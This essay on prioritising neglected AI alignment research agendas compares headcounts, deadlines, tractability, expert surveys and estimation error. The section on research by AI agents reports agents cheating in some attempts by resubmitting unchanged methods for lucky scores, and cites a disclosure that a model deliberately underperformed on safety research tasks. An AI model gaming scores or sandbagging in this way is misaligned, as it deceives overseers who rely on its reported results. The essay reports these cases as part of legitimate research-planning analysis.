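Suppose an agenda has three stages, each taking two years, and a deadline six years away. If nobody starts the first stage now, a thousand researchers who arrive in two years will be too late, and the size of X will have been no use to the funder. Only people who can start now can do useful work on the first stage, so she should divide by their number alone. If the deadline is five years away, the agenda will fail however many people join it, unless somebody can shorten a stage.

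Ord was less certain of this factor than of the others, and noted that the examples in the business literature involve delays of a couple of years at most. Two years is short compared with the 25 to 35 years he expected before most of the risk from AI, but it is most of the time available under Christiano's view. Agendas that depend on long training runs, or on new theory that others must absorb before they can use it, are most likely to have this problem.

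### Research by AI systems

AI systems now do some alignment research. If that work is included, a headcount of people may leave out most of the effort an agenda will receive before a deadline.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports on nine copies of its Claude Opus 4.6 model that worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of using a weak model to train a stronger one. This problem stands in for humans overseeing AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five more days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

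At 2,000 hours a year, that is $44,000 for an agent-year, compared with the $200,000 assumed earlier for a researcher-year. A $1 million grant would pay for five researcher-years or about 23 agent-years. If an agent-year counted as much as a researcher-year, one such grant spent on agents for heuristic explanations would more than double the 16 researcher-years its present staff would supply in five years.

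But Anthropic chose the problem because it was unusually easy to automate. Anthropic calls it "outcome-gradable", meaning that a single score measures success, and says most alignment research today is not. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks they had not seen but only 0.47 on coding tasks, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models.

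#### Agents against experienced researchers

A larger comparison followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery of users. They also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten, allowing up to eight hours each. Teams of five agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours, or about 32 agent-hours. Running the agent's model cost roughly $4 per agent-hour, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

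The researchers had one attempt each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. On the four problems where some human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, the agents needed 8.6 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a lucky score. Still, the cost difference is large enough that agents could be much less efficient per hour than people and remain cheaper.

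Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their scores in that study. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) appears to contradict this, with evidence that people still play a pivotal role when agents do research, especially in coming up with ideas. But that evidence comes from creating benchmarks, the sets of test tasks that researchers use to score models. In the August study, people had chosen and checked the benchmarks before the agents began. The two results are compatible if agents are good at improving a score and people are still better at deciding which score to improve.

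An experiment with less human direction supports the same conclusion. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes 936 agents that each led a study over 12 weeks, in areas including interpretability. Human reviewers and organisers set only the broad themes. The agents' papers scored higher than recent human preprints on rigour and clarity, but only 20 percent of them introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89 percent of the human papers. If the agents were counted as staff, their work would total 216 agent-years, 1.5 times all the FTEs on reverse engineering. A funder who cared only about new ideas would count each agent's paper as less than a quarter of a human one.

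#### Why agents' work does not simply add up

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute give a reason why more studies by agents may add little. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that much alignment research consists of tasks with no clear test of success, where human judgement is systematically flawed. Training rewards agents for work that humans approve of, so the errors that remain will be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents built from the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes.

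Shared mistakes put a limit on how much evidence a large number of agents can produce. If n studies have errors with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, their average is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent studies. With a correlation of 0.1, chosen for illustration, 100 studies are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of studies is ever worth more than ten. Human researchers share biases too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the correlation between agents to be stronger.

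Agents may also put less work into safety than their general ability suggests. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that its GPT-6 Astra model had deliberately underperformed on safety research tasks, and notes that no large, general benchmark measures how good models are at such research. Without one, a funder has little basis for converting agent-hours into FTEs on any particular agenda.

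#### Counting people and agents separately

The most useful distinction for an effort count is between work that agents can replace and work that makes agents more useful. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments from conceptual research, which includes designing benchmarks. He expects AI companies to automate experiments anyway, because the same skills improve AI capabilities. He concludes that this makes work that complements experiments, such as specifying what they should measure, a higher priority.

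Suppose two agendas have 40 people each and a deadline in five years, so people will contribute 200 researcher-years to each. Agents add the equivalent of another 1,000 to the first because a benchmark can score the work, but they add only 20 to the second, which is mostly conceptual. A newcomer who does the same work as the agents is worth 0.12 units on the first agenda and 0.66 on the second, although both have the same headcount today.

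If she designs benchmarks instead, she should be compared only with the people who set targets for the first agenda's agents, say three of the 40, because the agents can pursue only the targets that people set for them. The 1,000 agent-years make her work more important instead of crowding it, since each good benchmark directs more of them.

The five agendas in the running example would probably differ in which parts of the work agents could do. Data attribution has a fairly clear test, because researchers can remove the training examples that a method identifies, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Agents could therefore do a lot of the work, and future effort may far exceed the present 42 FTEs. In guaranteed-safe AI, software can check a formal proof, but people still have to judge whether the safety specification describes what they want. Researchers working on heuristic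 explanations have not settled what should count as an explanation, and agents may contribute little until someone does. After that, finding explanations might become a task that can be scored, and the agenda could receive more effort in a month than its five people have put in so far.

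## Estimating importance and tractability without counting neglect twice

Every calculation so far gave the agendas it compared the same importance and tractability, so they differed only in headcount. A funder who wants a usable ranking has to replace the 1,000 units and the 10 percent per doubling with her own estimates of V, the good that solving the whole problem would do, and of the share of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve, which gives k.

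If an analyst is not careful, an agenda's small headcount can raise her estimates of both importance and tractability. A problem that few people work on stays serious, so it looks important, and its obvious ideas remain untried, so it looks tractable. If she then divides by the headcount, the same fact has raised her estimate of marginal value three times. A small headcount can also be a reason to lower the estimate, because capable people had the chance to join the agenda and chose something else, perhaps because they could see that it led nowhere.

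### The 100-fold range

The scores that 80,000 Hours uses for comparing problems cover eight factors of ten for importance, six for neglectedness and four for tractability. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa argues that for problems people seriously consider, tractability covers only two or three. He assumes logarithmic returns and takes a 10 percent chance of success per doubling as the typical case. He then looks at what a tenfold difference in each direction would mean:

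- For a problem ten times as tractable, a single doubling of effort would be enough to solve it. Kwa thinks people rarely find such an opportunity that is also large and neglected.
- For a problem a tenth as tractable, each doubling solves 1 percent. Ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, would solve only 10 percent. Kwa thinks humanity could do far better than that on most problems that have a solution, and gives a Mars colony and the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, as examples.

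Most problems should therefore lie within a factor of ten of the typical case, which makes a 100-fold range.

The upper limit follows almost directly from the fact that a doubling of effort cannot solve more than the whole problem. The lower limit is a guess about what 1,000 times the effort would achieve, and hardly anyone has seen a research field grow that much. A funder can make this guess separately for each agenda. For heuristic explanations, 1,000 times the present effort means about 3,200 people. If she thinks they would have less than a 10 percent chance of success, the agenda falls below Kwa's range.

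One commenter tried to refute Kwa with a list of mathematical problems that a single high-school student might attempt. Squaring an 18-digit number by hand takes about 10 hours, while a research question far ahead of its time might take 100,000. That is a 10,000-fold range, but it shrinks to 100-fold without the very easy and very hard problems, and the commenter ended up agreeing with Kwa. The list is a loose test because it measures hours to a solution rather than the share solved per doubling. It does show that the range is narrow partly because people leave out hopeless problems before comparing, and nobody has done that for the roughly 70 agendas on Arb Research's list.

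#### Problems outside the range

Kwa names three kinds of exception: the returns curve may be far from logarithmic, the problem may have no solution, or nobody may have a plan of attack. As an example of the last kind, he quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity while he was there. Success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, but nobody knew how to begin.

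This exception may apply to alignment. Another commenter pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, sees no promising way to approach the core of the problem. If the institute is right, many agendas fall below Kwa's lower limit together.

A funder can allow for such cases by multiplying k by the chance that the agenda has a workable approach. If an agenda would solve 10 percent per doubling with a workable approach, but has only a 1 percent chance of having one, its k drops to 0.1 percent per doubling, a tenth of Kwa's lower limit.

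#### What the range means for a ranking

Kwa's argument, which people sometimes cite as a reason to rank by importance and headcount alone, gives some support to ranking by headcount when the gap between agendas is very large, and little support otherwise. A 100-fold range in tractability is wide enough to cancel even the 45-fold gap between heuristic explanations and reverse engineering, but this is unlikely. Suppose that each agenda's tractability could fall anywhere in the range, independently of the others and with equal ratios equally likely. The chance that reverse engineering is at least 45 times as tractable as heuristic explanations is then about 1.5 percent. Data attribution's lead over reverse engineering is only 3.3-fold, and the chance that a difference in tractability cancels it is 27 percent.

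### Why an agenda has few people

Kwa's critics think the argument fails for very neglected areas, where supporters of small agendas most need it. The commenter who had found no organisations working on extreme heat argued that so little effort is itself a sign of unusual difficulty. There may be no plan of attack, or the obstacle may be more ordinary. For example, a funder with an excellent idea for reducing air pollution in China might find that rules on foreign funding prevent her from spending any money on it. Or there may be no organisation to take the money. A funder can sometimes fix that by starting one, but this takes years, and the formula assumes that the next dollar buys work straight away.

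Suppose, for illustration, that half of all agendas have a workable approach, and that 60 percent of the unworkable agendas have fewer than ten people, but only 20 percent of the workable ones do. An agenda with fewer than ten people then has a 25 percent chance of being workable, against 67 percent for a larger one. She should therefore cut her tractability estimate for the small agenda by a factor of 2.7 relative to the large one, which reduces the 45-fold gap to 17-fold.

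For the headcount alone to close the gap, the small agenda's chance would have to fall to 1.5 percent. That would mean workable agendas almost never have fewer than ten people, but nearly every agenda starts with fewer than ten. So a low headcount is a reason to lower the tractability estimate by a factor of a few, and a larger reduction needs evidence about why the headcount is low.

#### New agendas

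A low headcount means very little if the agenda is new. The funder can check when the first important result appeared and whether the headcount has risen since. Almost nobody would have been working on emergent misalignment just before the first paper, and Arb Research describes it as a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of exciting work.

#### Unfashionable agendas

Researchers may avoid an agenda because it is hard to publish in, offers few jobs or needs an unusual background. If so, the funder should expect to find people who rate the agenda highly but work on something else for career reasons. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, suspect that something like this explains the popularity of evaluations and interpretability, where researchers can quickly make tangible, measurable and prestigious progress. But they did not ask the researchers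 about their motives. The neglectedness argument is strongest for an agenda that researchers avoid for these reasons, because its low headcount is weak evidence about how difficult the problem is.

#### Abandoned agendas

An abandoned agenda has older papers and former researchers, and the funder can ask those researchers why they stopped. If someone proved that the method couldn't work, the low headcount is justified. If the grant ran out, she learns nothing about whether the method works. If the AI models of the time were too weak for the experiments, she should ask whether today's are strong enough. An agenda's absence from a published list is poor evidence that it was abandoned, since the reviewers left out one whose researcher was still working on it.

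The headcount is also most misleading here, because it leaves out the people who tried and left. Their effort belongs in the cumulative total.

#### Agendas that informed people reject

Here the funder needs to know how many people looked closely at the agenda and turned it down. Ten researchers who read the main papers, understood them and independently decided against joining are stronger evidence against the agenda than a thousand who never heard of it. She should ask them for their specific objections and take these to the people working on the agenda. If those people have no answer, she should lower k by a lot. If all ten researchers rely on the same well-known critic, she should count them as one opinion.

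For heuristic explanations, that means finding mathematically trained researchers who have read the Alignment Research Center's work and chosen to work on something else. There may be few of them, in which case the low headcount reflects how few people could judge the agenda.

### Counting neglect twice

Suppose someone asks a funder how tractable the heuristic explanations agenda is. She reasons that only about five people work on it and that they can't have tried all the obvious ideas, so a newcomer would get a lot done. She gives it a high tractability score, then multiplies by neglectedness.

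Her reasoning about the newcomer was sound, but she was estimating progress per person, which is already tractability multiplied by neglectedness. Under the running assumptions, one more researcher solves about 4.6 percent of the problem in heuristic explanations and 0.1 percent in reverse engineering, a 45-fold gap. If she enters those figures as tractability and multiplies by 1/N again, the gap grows to 45 times 45, or about 2,000-fold.

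In practice the mistake is usually milder and harder to notice. She might raise the share solved per doubling from 10 to 30 percent because the agenda has so many untried ideas. One more researcher would then be worth 137 units instead of 46.

#### Asking about equal effort

A funder can avoid counting neglect twice by asking how tractable two agendas would be if each had the same number of people. For example, if 30 people worked on each, what share of the problem would the next 30 solve? Since the headcount is the same for both, it can't affect the comparison. The answer depends on whether researchers can tell quickly that an idea has failed, whether they have the data and tools they need, and whether they agree on what a solution would look like. Untried ideas still count in an agenda's favor if the funder thinks the first 30 people would not have tried them all.

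If she expects logarithmic returns, she can use the answer unadjusted, because the share solved per doubling is the same at every size. Otherwise she adjusts it using the returns curve. Suppose she thinks the agendas are equally tractable at 30 people, where one more researcher is worth 4.8 units on either. With a returns exponent of 0.5, she multiplies 4.8 by the square root of 30/N, where N is the agenda's actual headcount. This gives 14.8 units for heuristic explanations and 2.2 for reverse engineering. The gap is still 6.7-fold, and the calculation uses headcount only once.

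Asking each group how much more it could solve with double its current staff also avoids counting neglect twice, provided that people have that increase in mind. Someone on a five-person agenda may instead picture one new colleague or a team of twenty.

#### Importance and the part already solved

Neglect can also be counted twice through the estimate of importance. Suppose researchers have already solved 60 percent of a problem worth 1,000 units, and a funder enters the remaining 400 units as V. That is fine if she also measures tractability as a share of what is left. A doubling that solves 10 percent of the original problem solves 25 percent of the remainder, so either method gives 100 units. If she enters 400 but keeps the 10 percent, she gets 40. She has then discounted the agenda for its past progress, and she will discount it again when she divides by its large headcount.

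People tend to define a problem as the part that is still unsolved, without noticing that they do so. A commenter on Kwa's post observed that hardly anyone describes global undernourishment as more than 90 percent solved, although fewer than 10 percent of people are undernourished. Defining problems this way also makes them look more alike in tractability than they would if everyone measured progress from the beginning.

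### Agendas that affect each other's importance

The value of one agenda's success often depends on what happens on the others, but estimating V for one agenda at a time assumes that it doesn't. In Arb Research's list, researchers on sparse coding hope to identify deception inside a model, and researchers on reverse engineering hope to audit models with high confidence. A third agenda in the list, pragmatic interpretability, uses lighter tools instead of complete reverse engineering to detect problems such as hidden goals. If one of these agendas produced a reliable way to catch a deceptive model, the others would have much less left to contribute.

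When either of two agendas could remove a risk, the importance of one is

**value of removing the risk × chance that the other fails, given that this one succeeds**

If removing a risk is worth 1,000 units and one agenda has a 60 percent chance of removing it anyway, a second agenda aimed at the same risk is worth 400. Entering 1,000 for each would give a total of 2,000 units, twice the value of removing the risk.

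Other agendas depend on each other. For example, data attribution can find harmful training examples, but separate work has to establish what to train models on instead. When both must succeed to remove a risk, the importance of one is the value of removing that risk multiplied by the probability that the other succeeds.

The table uses an agenda the size of data attribution, with 42 FTEs, and a risk worth 1,000 units. All the figures are illustrative, and the two agendas' chances are independent.

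| Other agenda's chance of success | V if either would be enough | One more researcher | V if both are needed | One more researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 2.7 units | 200 | 0.7 units |
| 60% | 400 | 1.4 units | 600 | 2.0 units |

Suppose newcomers to the other agenda raise its chance of success from 20 to 60 percent. The value of one more researcher here then halves if either agenda's success would be enough and triples if both are needed, although nobody has joined or left this agenda. When both are needed, the agenda less likely to succeed is more important, because each agenda's importance depends on the other's chance of success. If the two are equal in size and tractability, a newcomer should therefore join the one less likely to succeed.

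The phrase "given that this one succeeds" matters because agendas often rely on the same assumption. Several kinds of interpretability research depend on models representing the world in terms that people can recognise, so several may succeed if that is true and most will fail if it is false. If the other agenda would succeed in 90 percent of the cases where this one does, this one adds only 100 units, even if the other's overall chance of success is 60 percent. An agenda that would work even if the assumption is false is worth much more, because it can succeed when the others fail.

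### Asking experts

A funder who doubts her own estimates can ask specialists. The most detailed attempt comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, for which O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, mostly people who had written the papers they used as examples of each area, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent chose the broad categories they knew about and rated the areas in them from 1 to 5, according to how strongly they agreed with two statements:

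- Importance: solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They dropped 29 areas with too few ratings, including everything on privacy, fairness, ethics and accountability. The table shows the top three and bottom three of the remaining 76, along with the three areas closest to agendas in the running example. None of the 105 areas is named after heuristic explanations.

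| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models scale | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 | 3–4 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 2 | 3 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 3 | 4 |
| Data auditing and filtering (includes data attribution) | 4.00 | 3.50 | 14.00 | 38 | 4 |
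| Verifiable and robust architectures (includes guaranteed-safe AI) | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 45 | 12 |
| Feature and circuit analysis (close to sparse coding and reverse engineering) | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 | 6–7 |
| Double descent and overparameterization | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 74 | 3 |
| Implicit bias of optimization algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 75 | 3 |
| Optimization and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 76 | 3 |

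Most of the top of the list is work on evaluating and monitoring models, and theory of how neural networks learn is at the bottom. Security work often scored high on importance and low on tractability. Access control, for example, averaged 4.75 on importance and 2.75 on tractability.

#### Using the scores in the formula

The tractability question in this survey is about the effect of a fixed $10 million, not a doubling of effort. Experts' answers already reflect how much effort an area receives, because the same money solves more of a problem when few people work on it. Dividing these scores by headcount would count neglect twice. At $200,000 per researcher-year, $10 million pays for 25 people for two years. If returns are logarithmic and each doubling of staff solves 10 percent of the problem, adding those 25 people would solve about 32 percent of the problem in heuristic explanations and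 2.3 percent in reverse engineering.

The scores also measure how strongly experts agree that an area is important, so a score of 5 does not mean an area is five times as important as one that scores 1. The top promise score is only 4.6 times the bottom one, whereas the largest headcount in the running example is 45 times the smallest. If a funder entered the importance scores as V, her ranking would therefore depend mostly on the headcounts. She would do better to ask each expert how many times as important one agenda is as another, and how many times as tractable it would be if both had equal staff.

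#### How far to trust the ranking

Three or four people determined the rankings at each end of the list. If one of the three who rated the top area's importance had given it a 3 instead of a 5, the area would have dropped to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues mostly recruited people who had published on these topics, so the ratings probably leave out many people who considered an area and decided against working on it. Those people's views matter most for a neglected agenda. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether respondents favoured their own work.

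Averages can hide disagreement. Verifiable and robust architectures had the widest spread of tractability ratings of any area. Only one set of answers fits the average and variance of its 12 ratings: five people strongly agreed that $10 million would bring significant progress, three strongly disagreed, and four were in between. The average of 3.33 is mildly optimistic, but few of the respondents were. A funder considering guaranteed-safe AI should run the calculation once for each camp and find out what they disagree about. Feature and circuit analysis, the closest match to the most crowded agendas in the running example, had the second-widest spread.

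Berg and colleagues ran an earlier survey of about 125 alignment researchers, recruited mainly through the web forum LessWrong. Respondents found evaluations and interpretability most promising, followed by practical methods such as further training and editing of models. They were less enthusiastic about getting AI systems to solve alignment, and least enthusiastic about theory. These results agree with the later survey on theory but seem to conflict with it on interpretability. The categories may explain the conflict, since O'Brien and colleagues split interpretability into several areas and ranked one of them, validating and applying interpretability methods, 13th. Respondents asked whether a direction is "promising" must also decide for themselves whether to allow for crowding.

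Respondents to the 2024 survey predicted one another's rankings very accurately, so the field's priorities are common knowledge. This could be because the evidence is clear or because researchers copy each other, and the survey can't show which. Respondents generally thought that current research was not on track to solve alignment and did not cover the plausible approaches well.

### The case for seeking out neglected approaches

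AE Studio, the company behind that survey, has built its alignment work on this idea. It argues that the space of possible approaches is vast and mostly unexplored, while talent and money go to a handful of agendas. It therefore tries many neglected ideas, hoping one works even if each has only a small chance. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in Arb Research's review, lists the effort at 15 FTEs. That figure isn't useful as an N because they work on several unrelated problems.

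The arithmetic can strongly favor funding many small approaches. Suppose a funder can pay for 60 people. Adding them all to reverse engineering would solve another 5 percent of its problem. She could instead set up 20 groups of three, each with its own approach. If each group had an independent 2 percent chance of doing as much good as solving reverse engineering completely, the chance of at least one success would be 33 percent. The small groups are the better choice if each has more than about a 0.26 percent chance.

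Few people could say with confidence whether an untried idea has a 2 percent or a 0.2 percent chance of working. The chance depends heavily on why the idea is neglected. If it is merely unfashionable, 2 percent may be reasonable, but if informed people have examined it and found a fatal flaw, even 0.2 percent may be too high. The approaches could also fail together for a shared reason, and the funder would have to find 20 capable groups.

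### Agendas that may do harm

A neglected approach can also make things worse. The work may speed up AI capabilities, or persuade people that an unsafe system is safe. Training a model on readings of people's brain activity, for example, might teach it to produce pleasing signals instead of useful behaviour. One agenda can damage another. Arb Research notes that supervising a model through its written reasoning works only while that reasoning stays faithful under training pressure. Researchers who trained models to make their reasoning look good could ruin the method for others.

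Even popular areas raise this concern. One of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents worried that research on forecasting new capabilities, the top-ranked area, would help people build those capabilities. A commenter on Kwa's post reports that Luke Muehlhauser, who has made AI governance grants for Open Philanthropy, thinks almost all the interventions he examines are as likely to do harm as good. His view was about governance, but funders of technical work have no obvious reason to assume they avoid the same problem.

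In the formula, V has to be the expected good minus the expected harm. Suppose success on an agenda of 3.2 people would do either 1,000 units of good or 1,000 units of harm. If the funder thinks good is 55 percent likely, V is 100 and one more researcher is worth 4.6 units. If she thinks it is 45 percent likely, V is −100 and one more researcher does 4.6 units of harm. On an agenda of 141 people, the same change in her opinion would move the value of one more researcher only from 0.1 to −0.1 units. Dividing by a small headcount magnifies harm as much as good, so she needs to be surer whether V is positive on a small agenda than on a large one.

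AE Studio is less worried about alignment research advancing capabilities. Its researchers look for methods that improve both, because it expects developers to keep a safety method that makes the model better and drop one that makes it worse. In the 2024 survey, most respondents disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. Berg and colleagues take this to mean the respondents believe capabilities work is moving so fast that alignment research is unlikely to speed it up much.

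The same marginal reasoning supports this up to a point. Capabilities research has far more people than any alignment agenda, so an alignment researcher who accidentally adds a little ordinary work to it hardly changes the total. But a new training method that every AI company adopts helps the whole field, so its effect doesn't shrink as the field grows. Companies are most likely to adopt methods that improve both alignment and capabilities.

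An agenda can also have a low headcount because people think it could do harm. If a dozen funders have turned an idea down because they thought it dangerous, the one who supports it may be the one who most underestimated the danger. People rarely publish their reasons for not working on something, so a funder has to ask them.

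## How errors in the counts pass into the ranking

Arb Research's reviewers spent about two hours on each agenda, so their headcounts could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Some errors cancel out completely when the agendas are ranked, but others tend to push the agendas with the least reliable counts to the top.

To put numbers on this, suppose each range is a 90 percent interval, so that a reviewer who wrote "10 to 100" was 90 percent sure of being right. Suppose also that the probabilities form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which makes half the midpoint as likely as double the midpoint. The width of the curve is then

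σ = ln(high / low) / 3.29

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the headcount. The middle 90 percent of a bell curve spans 3.29 standard deviations. A tenfold range gives σ = 0.70, and a twofold range gives 0.21. In the running example, heuristic explanations and guaranteed-safe AI have tenfold ranges, and the other three agendas have twofold ones.

### Common and differential errors

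If every count in the table is half the true figure, one more researcher on heuristic explanations is worth 23 units instead of 46, and one more on reverse engineering is worth about 0.5 instead of 1.0. The gap is still 45-fold. An error that multiplies every count by the same factor never changes the order of the agendas, but it does mislead a funder who compares alignment research with other uses of her money.

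A differential error, which affects agendas unequally, can change the order. Call an agenda's true count divided by its estimated count its undercount. If two agendas are equally important and tractable, their order reverses when

undercount of the smaller / undercount of the larger > estimated count of the larger / estimated count of the smaller

For data attribution (42 FTEs) and guaranteed-safe AI (32), the right-hand side is 1.34. If the figure for data attribution is correct, leaving eleven people out of the guaranteed-safe AI count is enough to reverse the order.

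#### Staff hidden inside companies

The people most likely to be missing from the 2025 headcount work at the large AI companies. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*, a reprint of Olson's column, reports a count by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373. The 2025 headcount lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic and 85 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, with no entry for xAI.

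Glass.ai's safety count included people who work on security or protect users' mental health, people who report bugs for a reward, and fellows on temporary contracts, so many of the 373 do no alignment research. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low and declined to give better ones.

Suppose companies have three times as many people on each agenda as the public record shows. The count is then correct for an agenda with nobody at a company, but the true count is twice the estimate for an agenda with half its known people at companies. The people and groups Arb Research names for guaranteed-safe AI are mostly nonprofits, academics and a British government research agency, while many of those it names for sparse coding work at OpenAI or Anthropic. If half of the known sparse-coding researchers are at companies and none of the guaranteed-safe AI researchers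 are, the gap between the two agendas widens from 2.2-fold to 4.5-fold, and guaranteed-safe AI is even more neglected by comparison.

Errors in the counts can also reverse the order of two agendas. If 80 percent of the known people working on sparse coding were at companies, but only 10 percent of those working on reverse engineering, the true counts would be 184 for sparse coding and 170 for reverse engineering. Sparse coding would then be more crowded, although its estimated headcount is half as large.

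A funder can't find out how many people the companies have left out, but she can look up where the known people on each agenda work. If a similar share of each agenda's known people work at companies, she can treat the missing staff as a common error and ignore them.

### Why an uncertain count raises the expected value

Using the midpoint of a range in V × k / N gives the median value of one more researcher. A funder who wants to do the most good on average needs the mean, which is higher. If heuristic explanations has 1.6 people instead of the midpoint of 3.2, the next one is worth 91 units, and if it has 6.3, the next one is worth 23. The average of these is 57, compared with 46 at the midpoint.

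For a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average of 1/N exceeds 1 over the median of N by a factor of

e^(σ²/2)

Uncertainty in a count raises the agenda's expected marginal value by 28 percent if the count has a tenfold range and by 2 percent if it has a twofold one. Heuristic explanations rises to 58 units while reverse engineering barely changes, so the ratio between them grows from 45 to 56. Guaranteed-safe AI's lead over data attribution grows from 1.34-fold to 1.68-fold, only because the count for guaranteed-safe AI is less certain.

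The extra value comes from the chance that the group is very small, where V × k / N overstates the most. The value of a whole additional person is about 40 units at the midpoint, as before, and about 46 on average over the range. The two corrections almost exactly cancel, so the funder ends up close to her original figure.

The true headcount N for heuristic explanations is also unlikely to be near 1, because five people are known to work on the agenda. If N ranges from 3 to 8, the average of 1/N would be only about 5 percent higher than 1 divided by the median of N.

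### How certain the order is

If the errors in two counts are independent, the chance that the agenda with the smaller estimate really has fewer people depends on

z = ln(ratio of the two estimates) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the widths for the two agendas. This is the gap between the estimates in units of their combined error. The chance is 50 percent when z is 0, 84 percent when it is 1 and 98 percent when it is 2.

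| Agendas (smaller estimate first) | Ratio of estimates | Chance that the order is right |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations, reverse engineering | 45 | over 99.9% |
| Heuristic explanations, guaranteed-safe AI | 10 | 99% |
| Sparse coding, reverse engineering | 2.0 | 99% |
| Data attribution, sparse coding | 1.7 | 96% |
| Guaranteed-safe AI, sparse coding | 2.2 | 86% |
| Guaranteed-safe AI, data attribution | 1.3 | 66% |

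How certain we can be about the order of two agendas depends on the width of their ranges as well as the gap between their estimates. The estimates for guaranteed-safe AI and sparse coding are further apart than those for data attribution and sparse coding, but their order is less certain because the range for guaranteed-safe AI is so wide. The probability that guaranteed-safe AI has fewer people than data attribution is not much above 50%, and the complete order of all five agendas can't be more certain than that.

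The ranges may be too narrow to treat as 90 percent intervals, since they came from two hours' work and the two published totals for interpretability differ at least threefold. If the ranges are only 50 percent intervals, the 66 percent figure falls to 57 percent, and the chance that sparse coding has fewer people than reverse engineering falls from 99 percent to 83 percent. The order of heuristic explanations and reverse engineering is still 98 percent certain.

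### Picking the smallest count

A funder who favors neglected agendas will usually scan a long list for the smallest headcounts rather than compare two agendas she chose in advance. Suppose a list contains ten agendas that each have exactly ten people, and each count has an error with σ = 0.70. The lowest count will typically be about 3.4 people, so the agenda at the top of her ranking will look about 2.9 times as good as it is. On the running assumptions, she expects 42 units from one more researcher and gets 14. This happens even though none of the counts is biased, because choosing the agenda that looks most neglected means choosing the one with the largest undercount.

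Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. Whenever people estimate the value of several options and choose the highest, they should expect the result to disappoint them, even if each estimate is right on average. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes textbook figures for options of equal true value. The average disappointment is about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error with three options and about twice the standard deviation with 30. Real differences between the options make it smaller, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007), they replaced the figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced:

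| Spacing of true values, in standard deviations of error | Average disappointment, as published in 2006 | Corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures also apply to headcounts on a logarithmic scale. If three agendas have 5, 10 and 20 people, and each count has a tenfold range, the agendas are each about one standard deviation from the next. A funder would correctly pick the smallest agenda 73 percent of the time, and would typically overestimate the value of her choice by about 46 percent. With 2.5, 10 and 40 people, she would be right 92 percent of the time and would typically overestimate by about 16 percent.

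#### When the errors differ in size

A statistician's blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), argues that the curse is excessive optimism about the value of the choice, not a bad decision. This is true when all the estimates are equally reliable. In the example of ten agendas with ten people each, the funder lost nothing by her choice, since all ten agendas were equally good.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate can be a mistake when some estimates are much noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with boxes of coins. One box has an estimate of 50 coins that can't be far off. Nine others have estimates that could be wrong by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest of these is 60. The box marked 60 looks best, but all nine of the noisier boxes contain 45 coins. With that many noisy estimates, one was likely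 to exceed 50 by luck.

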